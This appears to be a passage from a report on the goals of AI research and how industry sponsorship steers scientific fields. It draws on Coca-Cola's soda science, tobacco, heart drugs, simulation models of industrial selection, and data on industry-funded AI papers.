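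The book was widely read outside computer science and became a standard reference in computer ethics, but the work it criticised continued. Weizenbaum went further in a 1986 essay, *Not Without Us*. He told computer scientists that modern weapons depended on their labour, and that words like "understand" and "see" made them less aware of what they were making. He wanted each of them to keep asking, "What is the final application and use of the products of my work?" Jin and colleagues asked almost the same question nearly forty years later.

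In October 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about a billion dollars on machine intelligence over ten years. DARPA promised a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic co-pilot for the Air Force and a battle-planning system for the Navy. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that grew out of discussions at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, opposed the initiative. Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman set out the group's case in *Strategic Computing: An Assessment*.

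Both sides agreed that battles had become faster and harder to predict. DARPA argued in its plan that commanders therefore needed more flexible machines, because older programs with rigid logic would fail. The critics thought nobody should trust a machine with such decisions, because its designers could neither foresee nor test the situations in which it would matter most. The initiative missed many of its goals and ended in 1993. In their 2002 history of the programme, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman put much of the blame on the difficulty of making its separate technologies work together, so the protest probably had little to do with the outcome.

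Ornstein, Smith and Suchman argued that AI was too unreliable for war. More reliable AI would remove that objection, and a researcher can even read their critique as a list of problems to solve. Wiener's reason for refusing in 1947 still applies however much the machines improve.

### From Agre to Asilomar

Philip Agre, who earned his doctorate at MIT's AI laboratory, tried to explain why arguments like these made so little impression inside AI. In his 1997 essay *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, he wrote that his training had made him so used to turning every idea into a possible mechanism that at first he could barely read philosophy or social science, because anything he couldn't program seemed empty to him. He also reported that AI researchers told critics they had failed to grasp some basic technical point.

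Agre proposed that AI researchers combine "the craft work of design" with "the reflexive work of critique". Designers of interactive software and digital art took this up more readily than AI researchers did. Agre's account is based on his own memory of a single laboratory, but it offers an explanation, missing from *AI for Just Work*, of why intelligent and decent people might leave a goal unexamined. Their education can make the question of what their work is for sound confused.

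Machine-learning programs work by maximising or minimising an objective function, a formula for how well they are doing. In *Machine Learning that Matters*, a 2012 paper for a leading conference, Kiri Wagstaff, a machine-learning researcher at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, asked about the objective function of the field itself. By her count, 148 papers at the previous year's conference reported experiments, and only one interpreted its results in terms of the problem that the data came from. She proposed six targets for the field, including a human life saved by a machine's recommendation and $100 million saved through better decisions.

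Wagstaff complained that researchers had lost touch with practical uses, whereas Wiener and Weizenbaum objected to uses they could plainly see. Her targets also don't specify who should benefit, since a firm could save the $100 million by dismissing people. In 2024, David Rolnick and colleagues still saw a need to argue, in *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning*, that conferences undervalue work that begins with a real problem.

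Meanwhile, the field's own institutions had begun to ask about its direction. In 2008 AAAI set up a panel on AI's long-term future. According to AAAI's *Report from the Panel Chairs*, the panel's duties included reflecting on the value of "formulating guidelines for guiding research". In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, brought researchers to Asilomar in California, where they agreed on 23 principles. The first is that researchers should aim for "beneficial" rather than "undirected" intelligence.

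Conn (2017) asked several experts about this sentence for *Research for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the institute's website. Patrick Lin, a philosopher, agreed with having a positive goal but thought the principle might get stuck on "beneficial", which means different things to different people. John Havens, who ran an ethics initiative for the engineers' association IEEE, liked the word for the same reason. He thought it would force people to say who benefits and what they are putting first. The AI researcher Susan Craw found "undirected" strange and suggested talking about beneficial research instead.

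Lin's doubt looks justified, because the companies' mission statements have since shown how easy it is to promise to benefit humanity without naming a priority. Still, the principle was a change from McCarthy's position in 1973, since many prominent researchers now publicly accepted that studying intelligence for its own sake was not a sufficient goal.

### What the papers value

These disputes involved a few unusually outspoken people. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examines what ordinary research treats as important, using the 100 most highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The researchers went through each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and noted every property that the text presented as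 desirable. They started with a short list of ethical principles and added other values as they found them, ending with 59.

Performance appeared as a value in 96% of the papers, generalization in 89%, building on past work in 88%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. The team also graded how each paper justified its project: 68% mentioned no need in society, 17% mentioned one without explaining the connection, 11% explained it to some extent and 4% did so rigorously. Ninety-eight papers did not mention possible harms, one mentioned them and one discussed them.

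Pairs of researchers independently coded 40% of the papers and agreed on 87% of their decisions about sentences. Much of that agreement was easy to reach because most values are absent from most sentences. A stricter measure, which allows for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.45 for which values a paper contained, 0.60 for social need and 0.79 for harms. A second team might therefore label particular sentences differently, but it is unlikely to find that justice was common in these papers.

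The sample is a bigger limitation. Birhane and colleagues deliberately chose highly cited papers because these show what the community rewards. But the most cited machine learning papers tend to present general methods, which serve many purposes, so a researcher who develops a faster training algorithm has no particular social need to point to. The papers also date from 2019 or earlier, before NeurIPS began asking authors for broader impact statements, so the figure for harms reflects an older convention.

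Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, took a broader but less detailed approach. They labelled 1,032 sentences by hand for ten values, built word lists to detect those values, and applied the lists to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Researchers in AI fields such as computer vision stressed performance, generalizability and novelty, much as Birhane and colleagues had found. Those in computational biology, computer ethics and human-computer interaction were more likely to mention openness and less likely to mention efficiency or novelty.

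The two teams disagree about method. Birhane and colleagues tested automatic labelling and rejected it because it favours values that are easy to spot and misses those expressed subtly. Jiang and colleagues report fairly good accuracy for their word lists, from 0.71 to 0.88 out of 1. But if Birhane and colleagues are right, a word list would miss a passing concern for patients or workers. Abstracts also have little room for such concerns, so the larger study is better evidence for the ranking of technical values than for the absence of other values.

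Birhane and colleagues also argue that the field defines these values in ways that concentrate power, an interpretation that the percentages alone can't establish. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) makes a related case about deep learning, the approach behind today's AI. Deep learning's rise is usually attributed to its win in the 2012 ImageNet challenge, a contest in labelling photographs. The contest's organisers chose to score accuracy and supplied over a million labelled pictures for training, which suited methods that use large amounts of data and computing power. A measure that looked purely technical therefore helped to move the field towards work that rich organisations do best, even if nobody intended it.

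### What researchers say when someone asks them

Researchers write papers to get past reviewers, so their own views may differ from what they publish. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) and the AAAI panel have surveyed researchers, and Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) more recently conducted interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*.

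| Study | When people answered | Who they were | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | Autumn 2023 | 2,778 authors from six leading conferences and journals, 15% of those contacted | Forecasts |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June and July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI preprints, with a 7.6% response rate | Attitudes and worries |
| AAAI | Between summer 2024 and spring 2025 | 475 people, 67% of them academics and 53% from North America | The state of AI research |
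| Field and colleagues | August and September 2025 | 25 people out of 182 invited | AI that does AI research |

The UCL survey comes closest to asking about purposes. In it, 51% of respondents thought AGI was inevitable, 24% disagreed, and the rest took neither side. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely than others to favour rapid AI development. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that 29% of the whole sample wanted AI developed as quickly as possible, while four in ten were against this.

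When O'Donovan and colleagues asked how governments should change their funding of AI, respondents clearly preferred healthcare and education and were much less enthusiastic about military uses. So researchers do rank the purposes of their work when given a list. Two thirds also agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects.

When asked what worried them most, nearly a quarter of the researchers wrote about misuse, overuse or uncritical use, which are failings of the people who use the technology. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence here of a "division of moral labour", meaning that scientists answer for the research itself and leave its consequences to the rest of society. According to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, the same researchers want AI to reflect human values but pay no attention to social science research.

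We should treat all these figures with caution. Because the response rate was so low, people who care about social questions are probably overrepresented. The questionnaire was also only in English. The sample leans towards academics, which matters most for the majority view that industry has too large a role in setting priorities. Universities compete with companies for staff and computing power, so a professor who holds this view may be defending the public interest, her own department, or both.

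In the AAAI survey, 77% of respondents put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI. The question was leading, since few people would oppose an acceptable balance, and someone could want AGI because they expect the balance to be excellent. Other answers are more informative. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms exist, and that 82% wanted public control of any AGI that a private company develops. Support for public control reflects a view about whom AI should serve, and that view differs sharply from how the leading companies are organised.

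Some AAAI respondents saw the conflict in their own work. In the answers on ethics, one complained that former students were doing "exactly the opposite of what the world needs". About 58% of those who answered thought AI ethics research lacked resources.

The interviews by Field and colleagues show a similar conflict nearer the frontier. Of the 25 researchers, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Companies are working towards it anyway, and OpenAI's chief scientist has described automated researchers as a priority. One interviewee, a professor, expected that once people slow the process down, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". Eleven interviewees worked at leading AI companies or had done so, and at least six of them must have named this risk, since only five of the 25 did not.

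Twenty-five people are too few to represent anyone else, and ten of them came through personal recommendations and contacts at an AI safety training programme. People who call something a severe risk also don't necessarily oppose it, and some may work on it because they think careful people should get there first. But this group had certainly thought about where the work was going. If a field pursues a goal that its own members rank among the gravest dangers, the problem is probably not a lack of private reflection.

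### Is it a monoculture?

Jin and colleagues call the mainstream vision of AI a monoculture, in which one set of goals crowds out the rest. As evidence, they cite the values that Birhane and colleagues counted. They also cite the survey of 2,778 authors and widespread anxiety about being replaced by AI, both of which they take as signs of an aim "to surpass and replace humans".

The public's fears may not reflect what researchers want. The survey can't establish researchers' aims either, because it collected predictions and its wording deliberately excluded choices about building or adopting the technology. The question about how soon machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers included the instruction "*Think feasibility, not adoption*." Questions about particular tasks included an instruction to ignore whether a laboratory would choose to build the system. When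 asked about preferences, respondents disagreed on which pace of progress would make them most optimistic for humanity, with 35% choosing slower than the current speed, 38% faster and 27% no change. Seventy percent wanted society to give more priority to research on AI safety.

At most, the wording is evidence about how the future of AI is measured. The organisers thought it natural to use the date when people become unnecessary, and thousands of researchers answered without needing much explanation. But the organisers chose that measure because they were interested in extreme outcomes, so it may reflect their views more than the field's.

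The study by Birhane and colleagues is better evidence, but of something narrower. It shows that the values stated in the influential papers are nearly uniform, and that replacing human work is not among the six most common. An algorithm that performs well, generalizes and runs efficiently can find tumours, guide missiles or answer a call centre's phones. In terms of the four levels of purpose, the papers show agreement on the field's shared goal but contain very little about the ends it serves.

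The contrast between the surveys and the papers fits Jin and colleagues' explanation that grants and peer review favour some visions over others, but it also fits more ordinary explanations. The papers date from 2008 to 2019 and the surveys from 2023 onwards, so opinion may have shifted in between. The surveys also covered thousands of authors, most of whom will never write one of the most cited papers of the year. Technical papers aren't where people usually express their values, just as surgeons wouldn't be expected to discuss politics or religion in an article on stitching technique. Finally, researchers may favour healthcare in a survey but not work on it because changing topic could put their jobs at risk.

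"Crowding out" also implies that researchers tried to publish other kinds of work and failed. Counting the values in successful papers cannot show this, because it leaves out the rejected ones. Jiang and colleagues found communities within computer science that stress other values, and there are established conferences on fairness and on AI's social effects. So "dominant" is a safer word than "monoculture", at least until somebody compares submitted papers with accepted ones.

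This gap would be fairly easy to check. O'Donovan and colleagues used 43,325 articles to find researchers to survey, so anyone running a similar survey could ask respondents for permission to match their answers to their own papers. If researchers who want AI to serve health and education mostly publish on those subjects, the field is more varied than its most famous papers suggest. If their papers look like everyone else's, the next step would be to find out what they had wanted to work on and who turned it down.

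## How can a research community be steered when nobody lies or takes a bribe?

In the 1990s, as obesity rates rose in the United States, public health researchers began to blame sugary drinks, and some called for taxes on them. Coca-Cola responded by backing scientists who thought exercise mattered more than diet in fighting obesity, as the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh describes in *Soda Science* (2024). In *Big Food's Corporate Science Takes Firm Hold in China* (2024), she calls the result real science by eminent scientists, "but distorted by its aim". *Soda Science* is one of two books on industry and science that Jin and colleagues cite when they warn about manipulation in AI.

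### Exercise before diet

Coca-Cola worked largely through the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), a Washington non-profit that Coca-Cola vice president Alex Malaspina founded in 1978. Most of ILSI's money came from companies. Its Chinese branch opened in 1993 under Chen Chunming, a nutritionist who had been the first head of what is now China's Center for Disease Control. The branch had its offices in the Ministry of Health and did more about obesity than the ministry did.

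For *The soda industry and anti-obesity policy*, Greenhalgh interviewed 25 Chinese obesity specialists and other insiders in 2013 and counted the obesity activities in the branch's newsletters. She found that from 1999 to 2003, 42% of these activities focused on diet and none on exercise. Exercise rose to 37% in the next six years and to 60% from 2010 to 2015, when only 23% focused on diet. Most of the foreign experts who spoke at the branch's international conferences had ties to ILSI or Coca-Cola. At a conference in 2013, Coca-Cola's chief science and health officer, Rhona Applebaum, said, "It's not our science, it's theirs." She was right in a sense, because the company had picked researchers who already put exercise first.

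China's national health plans came to stress fitness and education about healthy living. Their nutritional targets focused mostly on salt. When Greenhalgh published her study in 2019, the country had neither a tax on sugary drinks nor limits on advertising food to children, though the World Health Organization recommends both. Greenhalgh told Cheng in the interview *Soda Science* that Chinese experts thought they were getting the best international science when it was "merely the best-funded and best-promoted science".

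It is hard to say how much of this Coca-Cola caused. The figures for 1999 to 2003 are based on only twelve activities, and a 2004 WHO strategy had already treated exercise as equally important as diet. Greenhalgh also points out that governments save money and avoid embarrassment by treating weight as a personal responsibility, so Chinese officials might have preferred exercise anyway. ILSI told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that there had been "bumps along the way". Coca-Cola said it had stopped providing most of the funding for scientific studies.

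The American side of the story involved more concealment. In 2014 Applebaum sent a few academics a proposal for a Global Energy Balance Network, which would promote the idea that people can avoid obesity by burning off what they eat and drink. *Science organisations and Coca-Cola's 'war' with the public health community* (Barlow, Serôdio and colleagues, 2018) prints extracts from the proposal, which a campaign group obtained through a freedom of information request. The proposal described the network as both an "honest broker" and a "weapon" in a "growing war" between public health and industry. Coca-Cola spent $1.5 million on the network. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, two of its founding members had already received $4 million in research funds from the company. The New York Times revealed the funding in August 2015, Applebaum lost her job, and the network soon closed.

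Coca-Cola then published lists of the researchers it had supported. Serôdio, McKee and Stuckler (2018), in *Coca-Cola – a model of transparency in research partnerships?*, checked the lists against the funding statements in scientific papers. They found 907 authors whose papers met Coca-Cola's own criteria for the lists, but only 42 of them were listed. Not every co-author receives a grant personally, but 152 of the papers had no author on the lists.

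The network was manipulative because its influence depended on people not knowing who was behind it. In China, by contrast, researchers regarded corporate funding as routine, though few understood ILSI's arrangements in detail. The leaders of ILSI's branch there believed that banning advertising and product endorsement kept its science unbiased, but the companies exerted their influence through the choice of questions and speakers.

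A smaller example comes closer to steering without deceit. In 2012 Coca-Cola gave $100,000 to an international conference on physical activity. *Big food and drink sponsorship of conferences and speakers* quotes an email in which Applebaum wrote that this "allowed us two panels", which the company had no part in designing "other than suggesting a topic area". Even if every speaker was independent and honest, the company still influenced what the audience heard about.

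### What tobacco and drug companies did differently

Tobacco companies lied about smoking, but part of their strategy required no dishonesty from scientists. The companies' own research had already linked smoking to disease when they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954 to pay for outside studies (Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, *Merchants of Doubt*, 2010). The committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose research convincingly showed that asbestos causes lung cancer. His finding was important, and it gave cigarette makers another cause of lung cancer to point to.

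*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this method "industrial distraction". The problem lay more in how projects were selected than in the projects themselves. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) reports that lawyers usually made the funding decisions and turned down any proposal that acknowledged the dangers of smoking.

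Drug companies have also influenced whose names appear on medical articles. In *Ghost-Managed Medicine* (2018), the other book that Jin and colleagues cite, Sergio Sismondo describes how companies plan series of articles, hire professional writers to draft them and recruit academics as the named authors. The data may be sound, but readers mistake a marketing plan for the independent opinions of many doctors.

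Checks on the quality of individual studies miss much of this influence. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2018), a systematic review, found that drug and device studies sponsored by their manufacturers reported more favourable results than other studies. Yet the sponsored studies were no worse on most measures of sound method, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received the treatment.

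The choice of comparison may explain part of this. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview which found that most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. Even a flawless trial of this kind doesn't show whether a rival's drug works better.

Sponsors also affect which subjects researchers study. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Lisa Bero, who studies bias in research, described a review of 36 studies from several fields. Nineteen of them compared research topics by sponsor, and they showed that industry favours questions about things it can sell. Among projects paid for by the food industry, for example, 40% looked at lack of exercise as a cause of ill health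 and 10% at highly processed food.

Not everyone accepts that universities' agendas have shifted much. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that some researchers found no significant skew from commercial ties, but also that surveys can miss influences that respondents are unaware of. Another method, comparing research topics by sponsor, can't show whether the money changed what scientists studied or went to scientists who were already studying those topics. Even in the second case, the money can change a whole field.

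### Industrial selection

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) takes its main example from heart medicine. In the late 1970s, many cardiologists thought that drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats would save lives. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who had proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could be dangerous, and his group judged them by whether patients survived. Researchers such as Joel Morganroth judged them by whether the irregular heartbeats became rarer. Their measure was a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what people care about. It took days or weeks to measure, whereas survival took years and cost far more.

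Drug companies preferred to work with researchers who used the proxy. They arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs, where one speaker called measuring cardiac deaths "unreasonably expensive". R. A. Winkle, who also used the proxy and had industry funding, noticed potentially deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously. The companies cancelled his contracts without attacking him. During the 1980s the proxy became the field's default method, even among researchers without industry money.

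The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then tested whether antiarrhythmic drugs reduced deaths. In its preliminary report of 1989, 56 of 730 patients taking one of two such drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. Estimates of how many people such drugs killed range from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands. Many industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial, which suggests that they sincerely wanted to know the answer.

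Holman and Bruner think the main cause was "industrial selection", in which a sponsor funds researchers whose honest methods already suit it, so that those methods spread. They tested the idea in a computer simulation, which works roughly as follows:

1. Twenty researchers compare giving a drug, which truly succeeds 45% of the time, with withholding it, which succeeds 50% of the time.
2. Each has a slightly different way of measuring success. Some methods make the drug look better than it is, and some make it look worse.
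3. In every round, each researcher tries whichever option seems better and updates that belief from the results, including those of colleagues. The update follows Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives.
4. Now and then someone leaves and a newcomer arrives. Newcomers copy the method of an existing researcher, and are more likely to copy one who runs many trials.
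5. A company pays for extra trials by researchers whose methods flatter the drug by more than a set amount.

The company's money never changes a funded researcher's method, and nobody trusts the company's opinion. But suppose two researchers each run 75 trials a round and the company pays one of them to run 100 more. That researcher is more than twice as likely as the other to train the next newcomer, and also supplies more of the evidence that colleagues see. In the simulations, even modest funding made the group less likely to settle on the better option, and larger sums reduced the chance further. The company had no effect when everyone measured success in the same way, because it then had no measure to favor over another.

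A simplified calculation, which leaves out beliefs and evidence, illustrates how quickly selection can work. Suppose two groups of laboratories use different methods and start out equal in size, but one grows 1.5 times as fast as the other in each round of funding and hiring. After five rounds, it is about 7.6 times as large as the other and makes up 88% of the field. If it grows only 1.1 times as fast, it makes up 62% after five rounds. A newcomer would see a field that mostly agreed, even though no laboratory had changed its method.

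Independent funding doesn't necessarily help. Holman and Bruner added to their model a public agency that supported anyone who ran at least 75 trials a round. A researcher who could run only 60 unaided would qualify if a company paid for another 20, and would then receive public money as well. Rewarding productivity made the group less reliable. The agency did much better when it ignored company-funded trials in deciding who qualified. Holman and Bruner admit that scientists may object to this policy, since it disregards work that could be sound.

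The simulation shows that selection can mislead an honest field, but not how often this happens. The simulated researchers often settled on the worse option even when no company was involved, if their methods differed enough. The heart researchers also had ordinary conflicts of interest, and the historical record isn't enough to fully separate the effects of those conflicts from the effects of selection.

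### Selective sharing

A sponsor can mislead people outside a field without funding any research. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) model scientists who compare a familiar treatment with a new one that is slightly better. Policy makers, who run no experiments, start out doubtful about the new treatment and hear directly from only some of the scientists. A propagandist sees everyone's results and shows the policy makers those that make the new treatment look worse.

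A propagandist can mislead people by circulating only the honest studies whose results are misleading by chance. Suppose a treatment works 60% of the time and laboratories test it on ten patients each. About one study in six will record four successes or fewer. If a hundred laboratories each run one study, the propagandist will have about 17 of these to circulate, with an average of 3.6 successes in ten. Anyone who saw only these would think the treatment works less than half the time, though every number in them is correct. Larger studies are much less likely to mislead in this way. When each study has a hundred patients, only about one in sixty records fewer than 50 successes.

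In the model, the scientists' evidence and the propagandist's pull a policy maker's beliefs in opposite directions. Suppose twenty laboratories run ten-patient studies of this treatment in every round, and the policy maker wants to know whether its true success rate is 60% or 40%. If the policy maker updates by Bayes's rule, the propagandist's selection will on average outweigh the honest evidence unless the policy maker also hears directly from at least five of the laboratories. With forty laboratories, the policy maker needs to hear from ten, because more research also produces more flukes for the propagandist to select.

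In many of the simulations, the scientists converged on the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite. The propagandist did best when the treatments differed only slightly and the studies were small. A long scientific debate also helped the propagandist under those conditions, because it left more time to circulate flukes.

Weatherall and colleagues compared this with biased production, in which a company runs its own studies and publishes only the convenient ones. A company that could afford to treat 1,000 patients would do best to run 1,000 studies with one patient each and publish those in which the treatment failed. Something so crude would fool nobody, but companies do use less extreme versions. Bero told the National Academies workshop that internal documents showed a company had left a cluster of disappointing trials of its drug gabapentin unpublished. Sharing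 other people's results is often more effective than biased production, as well as cheaper and harder to detect.

Even people with no interest in the outcome can have a similar effect. When Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist in their model with a journalist who always reported one result for each side, the policy makers still moved towards the truth, but usually much more slowly. The evidence for what happened with tobacco comes from company documents. The model makes it more plausible that the strategy worked, but Weatherall and colleagues don't claim that a model can prove it.

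### What unexamined goals add

The scientists in both models want only the truth, but someone still steers them or their audience. So steering doesn't require unexamined goals, though such goals probably make it easier.

A research community can be steered through gradual change, which people need a standard to notice. At ILSI's Chinese branch, exercise took up more of the programme over sixteen years, without anyone having to announce that diet no longer mattered. Somebody who attended every meeting might have seen only a series of reasonable events. To object, they would have needed to compare the whole programme with what was known about reducing obesity.

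A research community can also be steered when a proxy replaces the goal it stands for. Cardiologists adopted a regular heartbeat as a quick measurement, built careers on it and for some years rarely checked whether it predicted survival, though they never decided that it mattered more than survival. AI researchers run the same risk with benchmarks, including those they treat as steps towards AGI. Getting a score may take an afternoon, while finding out whether a system helps patients could take years.

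Researchers then adopt the convenient choice because it helps their careers, following the "paths of least resistance" that Jin and colleagues describe. A young cardiologist in the early 1980s could complete several studies of heartbeats in the time that one survival trial would take. Choosing heartbeats meant having more papers to show a hiring committee and using a method reviewers already accepted, while choosing survival meant defending the cost and delay to every funder. A cardiologist could choose heartbeats for these reasons without having any opinion about drug companies.

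Jin and colleagues list the equivalents in AI, such as fashionable topics, popular benchmarks and standard ways of evaluating and reporting results. Researchers who follow these don't have to justify their choices. Those who depart from them have to keep doing so, while a sponsor can steer researchers just by making one path slightly easier, for example by supplying free data or equipment.

Yet the heartbeat measure was already quicker and cheaper than counting deaths before any company promoted it. A field can therefore drift towards a poor goal without anyone steering it, and asking who benefits may not identify anyone responsible. It is more useful to ask whether the easy measure still tracks what people want.

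### Would reflection be enough?

The history only partly supports the premise that researchers who haven't examined their goals are easier to steer. Lown had thought carefully about the purpose of heart drugs, but the field adopted the proxy despite his caution. Winkle changed his methods after seeing a danger, and the companies moved on to other researchers. In ten of the 36 studies in the review that Bero described, researchers reported on their own experiences. They generally knew that sponsorship could influence their priorities, but knowing this was evidently not enough to prevent it.

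Private reflection could still matter if many people acted on it. In the earlier example of two groups of laboratories, one grows 1.5 times as fast as the other. Suppose that in every round a tenth of the favoured laboratories examine their purpose and switch to the other group's methods. After five rounds the favoured group has 64% of the field instead of 88%, and its share eventually levels off at 70%. Reflection limits the favoured group's share but still leaves it with most of the field. Even this result is optimistic, because it assumes that laboratories which switch can find other money. Those that can't may have to close, which would remove them from the field.

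Reflection probably protects readers better than it protects researchers. The policymakers in the selective-sharing model take every study at face value. If they asked who had picked the studies and why, they could look for the missing ones or give the selection less weight. But a propagandist may be a respected scientist. Weatherall and colleagues also warn that some plausible rules for discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently divided.

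Researchers can also examine a goal together and agree on what counts as success. If everyone measures success in the same way, a sponsor can't favour one method over another. But researchers can agree on the wrong standard. If all cardiologists had agreed to judge drugs by whether they reduced irregular heartbeats, the companies would not have needed to choose which researchers to fund, and patients would still have died. Holman and Bruner's simulation leaves out this danger because it assumes that researchers' errors average out around the truth. A field that adopts a common standard needs a few people with the money and freedom to test it, as the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial did.

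Each way of steering calls for a somewhat different remedy.

| Way of steering | What the sponsor does | Can reflection help? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial selection | Funds researchers whose methods already suit it | A little, if researchers can afford to switch | Public funders that discount sponsored output, and independent tests of proxies |
| Distraction | Pays for sound research on other causes | Yes, if people ask which causes get little study | Public money for neglected questions |
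| Selective sharing | Circulates convenient results by independent scientists | Yes, among readers | Larger studies, and summaries of all the evidence |
| Biased production | Publishes only the convenient studies of its own | Only if readers suspect that studies are missing | Registration of studies before they start, and full publication |
| Ghost management | Plans articles and recruits academics as authors | Yes, among academics asked to sign | Strict rules on authorship |

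Most of the remedies require spending money or enforcing a rule. Hiring matters too, since a committee that counts papers will favour whoever had the resources to write the most. Weatherall and colleagues recommend giving more credit for a single strong study, even one that finds no effect, than for many weak ones with surprising results. This would help against selective sharing, though it could favour rich laboratories, which can best afford large studies.

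So the premise holds in a weaker form. People who have examined a goal are better able to notice that it serves someone else, but they can resist it only if refusing doesn't end their careers. Jin and colleagues suggest public meetings and advisory boards to help set research agendas. Such a system would still require reflection, because somebody has to decide which proxies to test and which neglected questions deserve funding.

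### How far the comparison with AI goes

Several conditions for industrial selection exist in AI. Researchers use different methods for honest reasons, productivity depends heavily on money and computing power, and productive groups train many of the newcomers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) also finds that industry-funded papers increasingly cite one another, which suggests that this research is becoming insular.

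Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that technology companies already influence research on their products' effects, sometimes subtly. In a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta's researchers used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1. Joint studies with academics on possible harms around the 2020 US election used a stricter method that corrects for testing many outcomes. One of these found a 2.6% drop in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform. Its corrected p-value of 0.076 did not count as significant, but would have in the well-being study. The stricter method is good practice, and nobody needs to have cheated. But if companies test for benefits leniently and for harms strictly, the published record will make their products look better than they are.

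The comparison with tobacco and soda is weaker in other ways. Those industries wanted scientists to doubt the true claim that their products caused harm, whereas most AI research tries to make something work. A goal such as automating office jobs can be unwise or unfair, but it can't be false the way a claim about a drug can. The models therefore apply most directly to research on AI's effects, for example on employment or mental health, and less directly to the choice of what to build. Funding can still make one goal dominant, but no later trial will reveal that the goal was a bad choice, as a trial can reveal that a drug causes deaths.

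AI companies also do much of the research themselves. This makes their interest easier to see in one respect, because a paper by a company's employees usually lists their employer, while the Global Energy Balance Network hid its sponsor. But it also gives the companies more control, since they hold the data about how people use their products and their scientists generally need permission to publish. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to a world in which only oil companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate.

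Hiring by companies may even work against selection within universities. A sponsored professor in Holman and Bruner's model trains more newcomers, but a professor who leaves for a company may stop training doctoral students. That professor's methods could still spread through internships, software and papers, so the net effect is uncertain.

The companies' motives are also harder to establish. Historians know what the tobacco industry intended because lawsuits forced it to release its internal documents. Abdalla and Abdalla, who compare technology companies with tobacco companies, say they can't prove that the technology companies intended to influence academia. They also admit that they chose tobacco partly because readers react badly to it, which is a reason to judge each mechanism in the comparison separately. And while cigarette makers denied for decades that their product was dangerous,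 some AI leaders publicly warn about the dangers of their own technology, as Amodei did when he called for companies to pace the most advanced systems.

Such warnings can also serve a company's interests, especially if governments then ask the same company how to regulate the danger. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises an article on how evidence should guide AI policy for not disclosing that five of its seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies, including one who was a vice president at Meta. The article's arguments might have been right, but readers had good reason to want to know who employed the authors.

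## Who pays for AI research, and has it changed what gets studied?

Technology companies, armed forces and wealthy donors all pay for AI research. This is fairly easy to show, because papers name their funders and their authors' employers. As in health research, it is much harder to show that the money changed what researchers study. So we need to distinguish evidence that a sponsor funds work in a field from evidence that it changed the field's direction.

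### Company money in published papers

Gnewuch and colleagues at the University of Göttingen studied 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, using a database of the funders named in papers' acknowledgements. The share of papers with company funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The data for 2018 to 2022 also include how much attention each kind of paper attracted.

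| Funder named in the paper | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | Share of its references that go to the ten main fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 77% |
| A public or non-profit body | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 75% |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 72% |

Public and non-profit bodies paid for about five times as many papers as companies did, but the company-funded papers received more citations. Gnewuch and colleagues class 12% of company-funded papers as highly cited, compared with 4% of publicly funded papers and 2% of unfunded ones. They set a separate threshold for each group, the largest number h such that h papers in the group had at least h citations each. A publicly funded paper therefore needed 893 citations to qualify, a company-funded one 570 and an unfunded one 380. Because these thresholds differ, the medians are a fairer comparison.

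Funding type also explains little of the variation in papers' citation counts. The reported correlation is 0.133, which Gnewuch and colleagues interpret as 13% of the variation, but the share explained is the square of the correlation, or about 2%.

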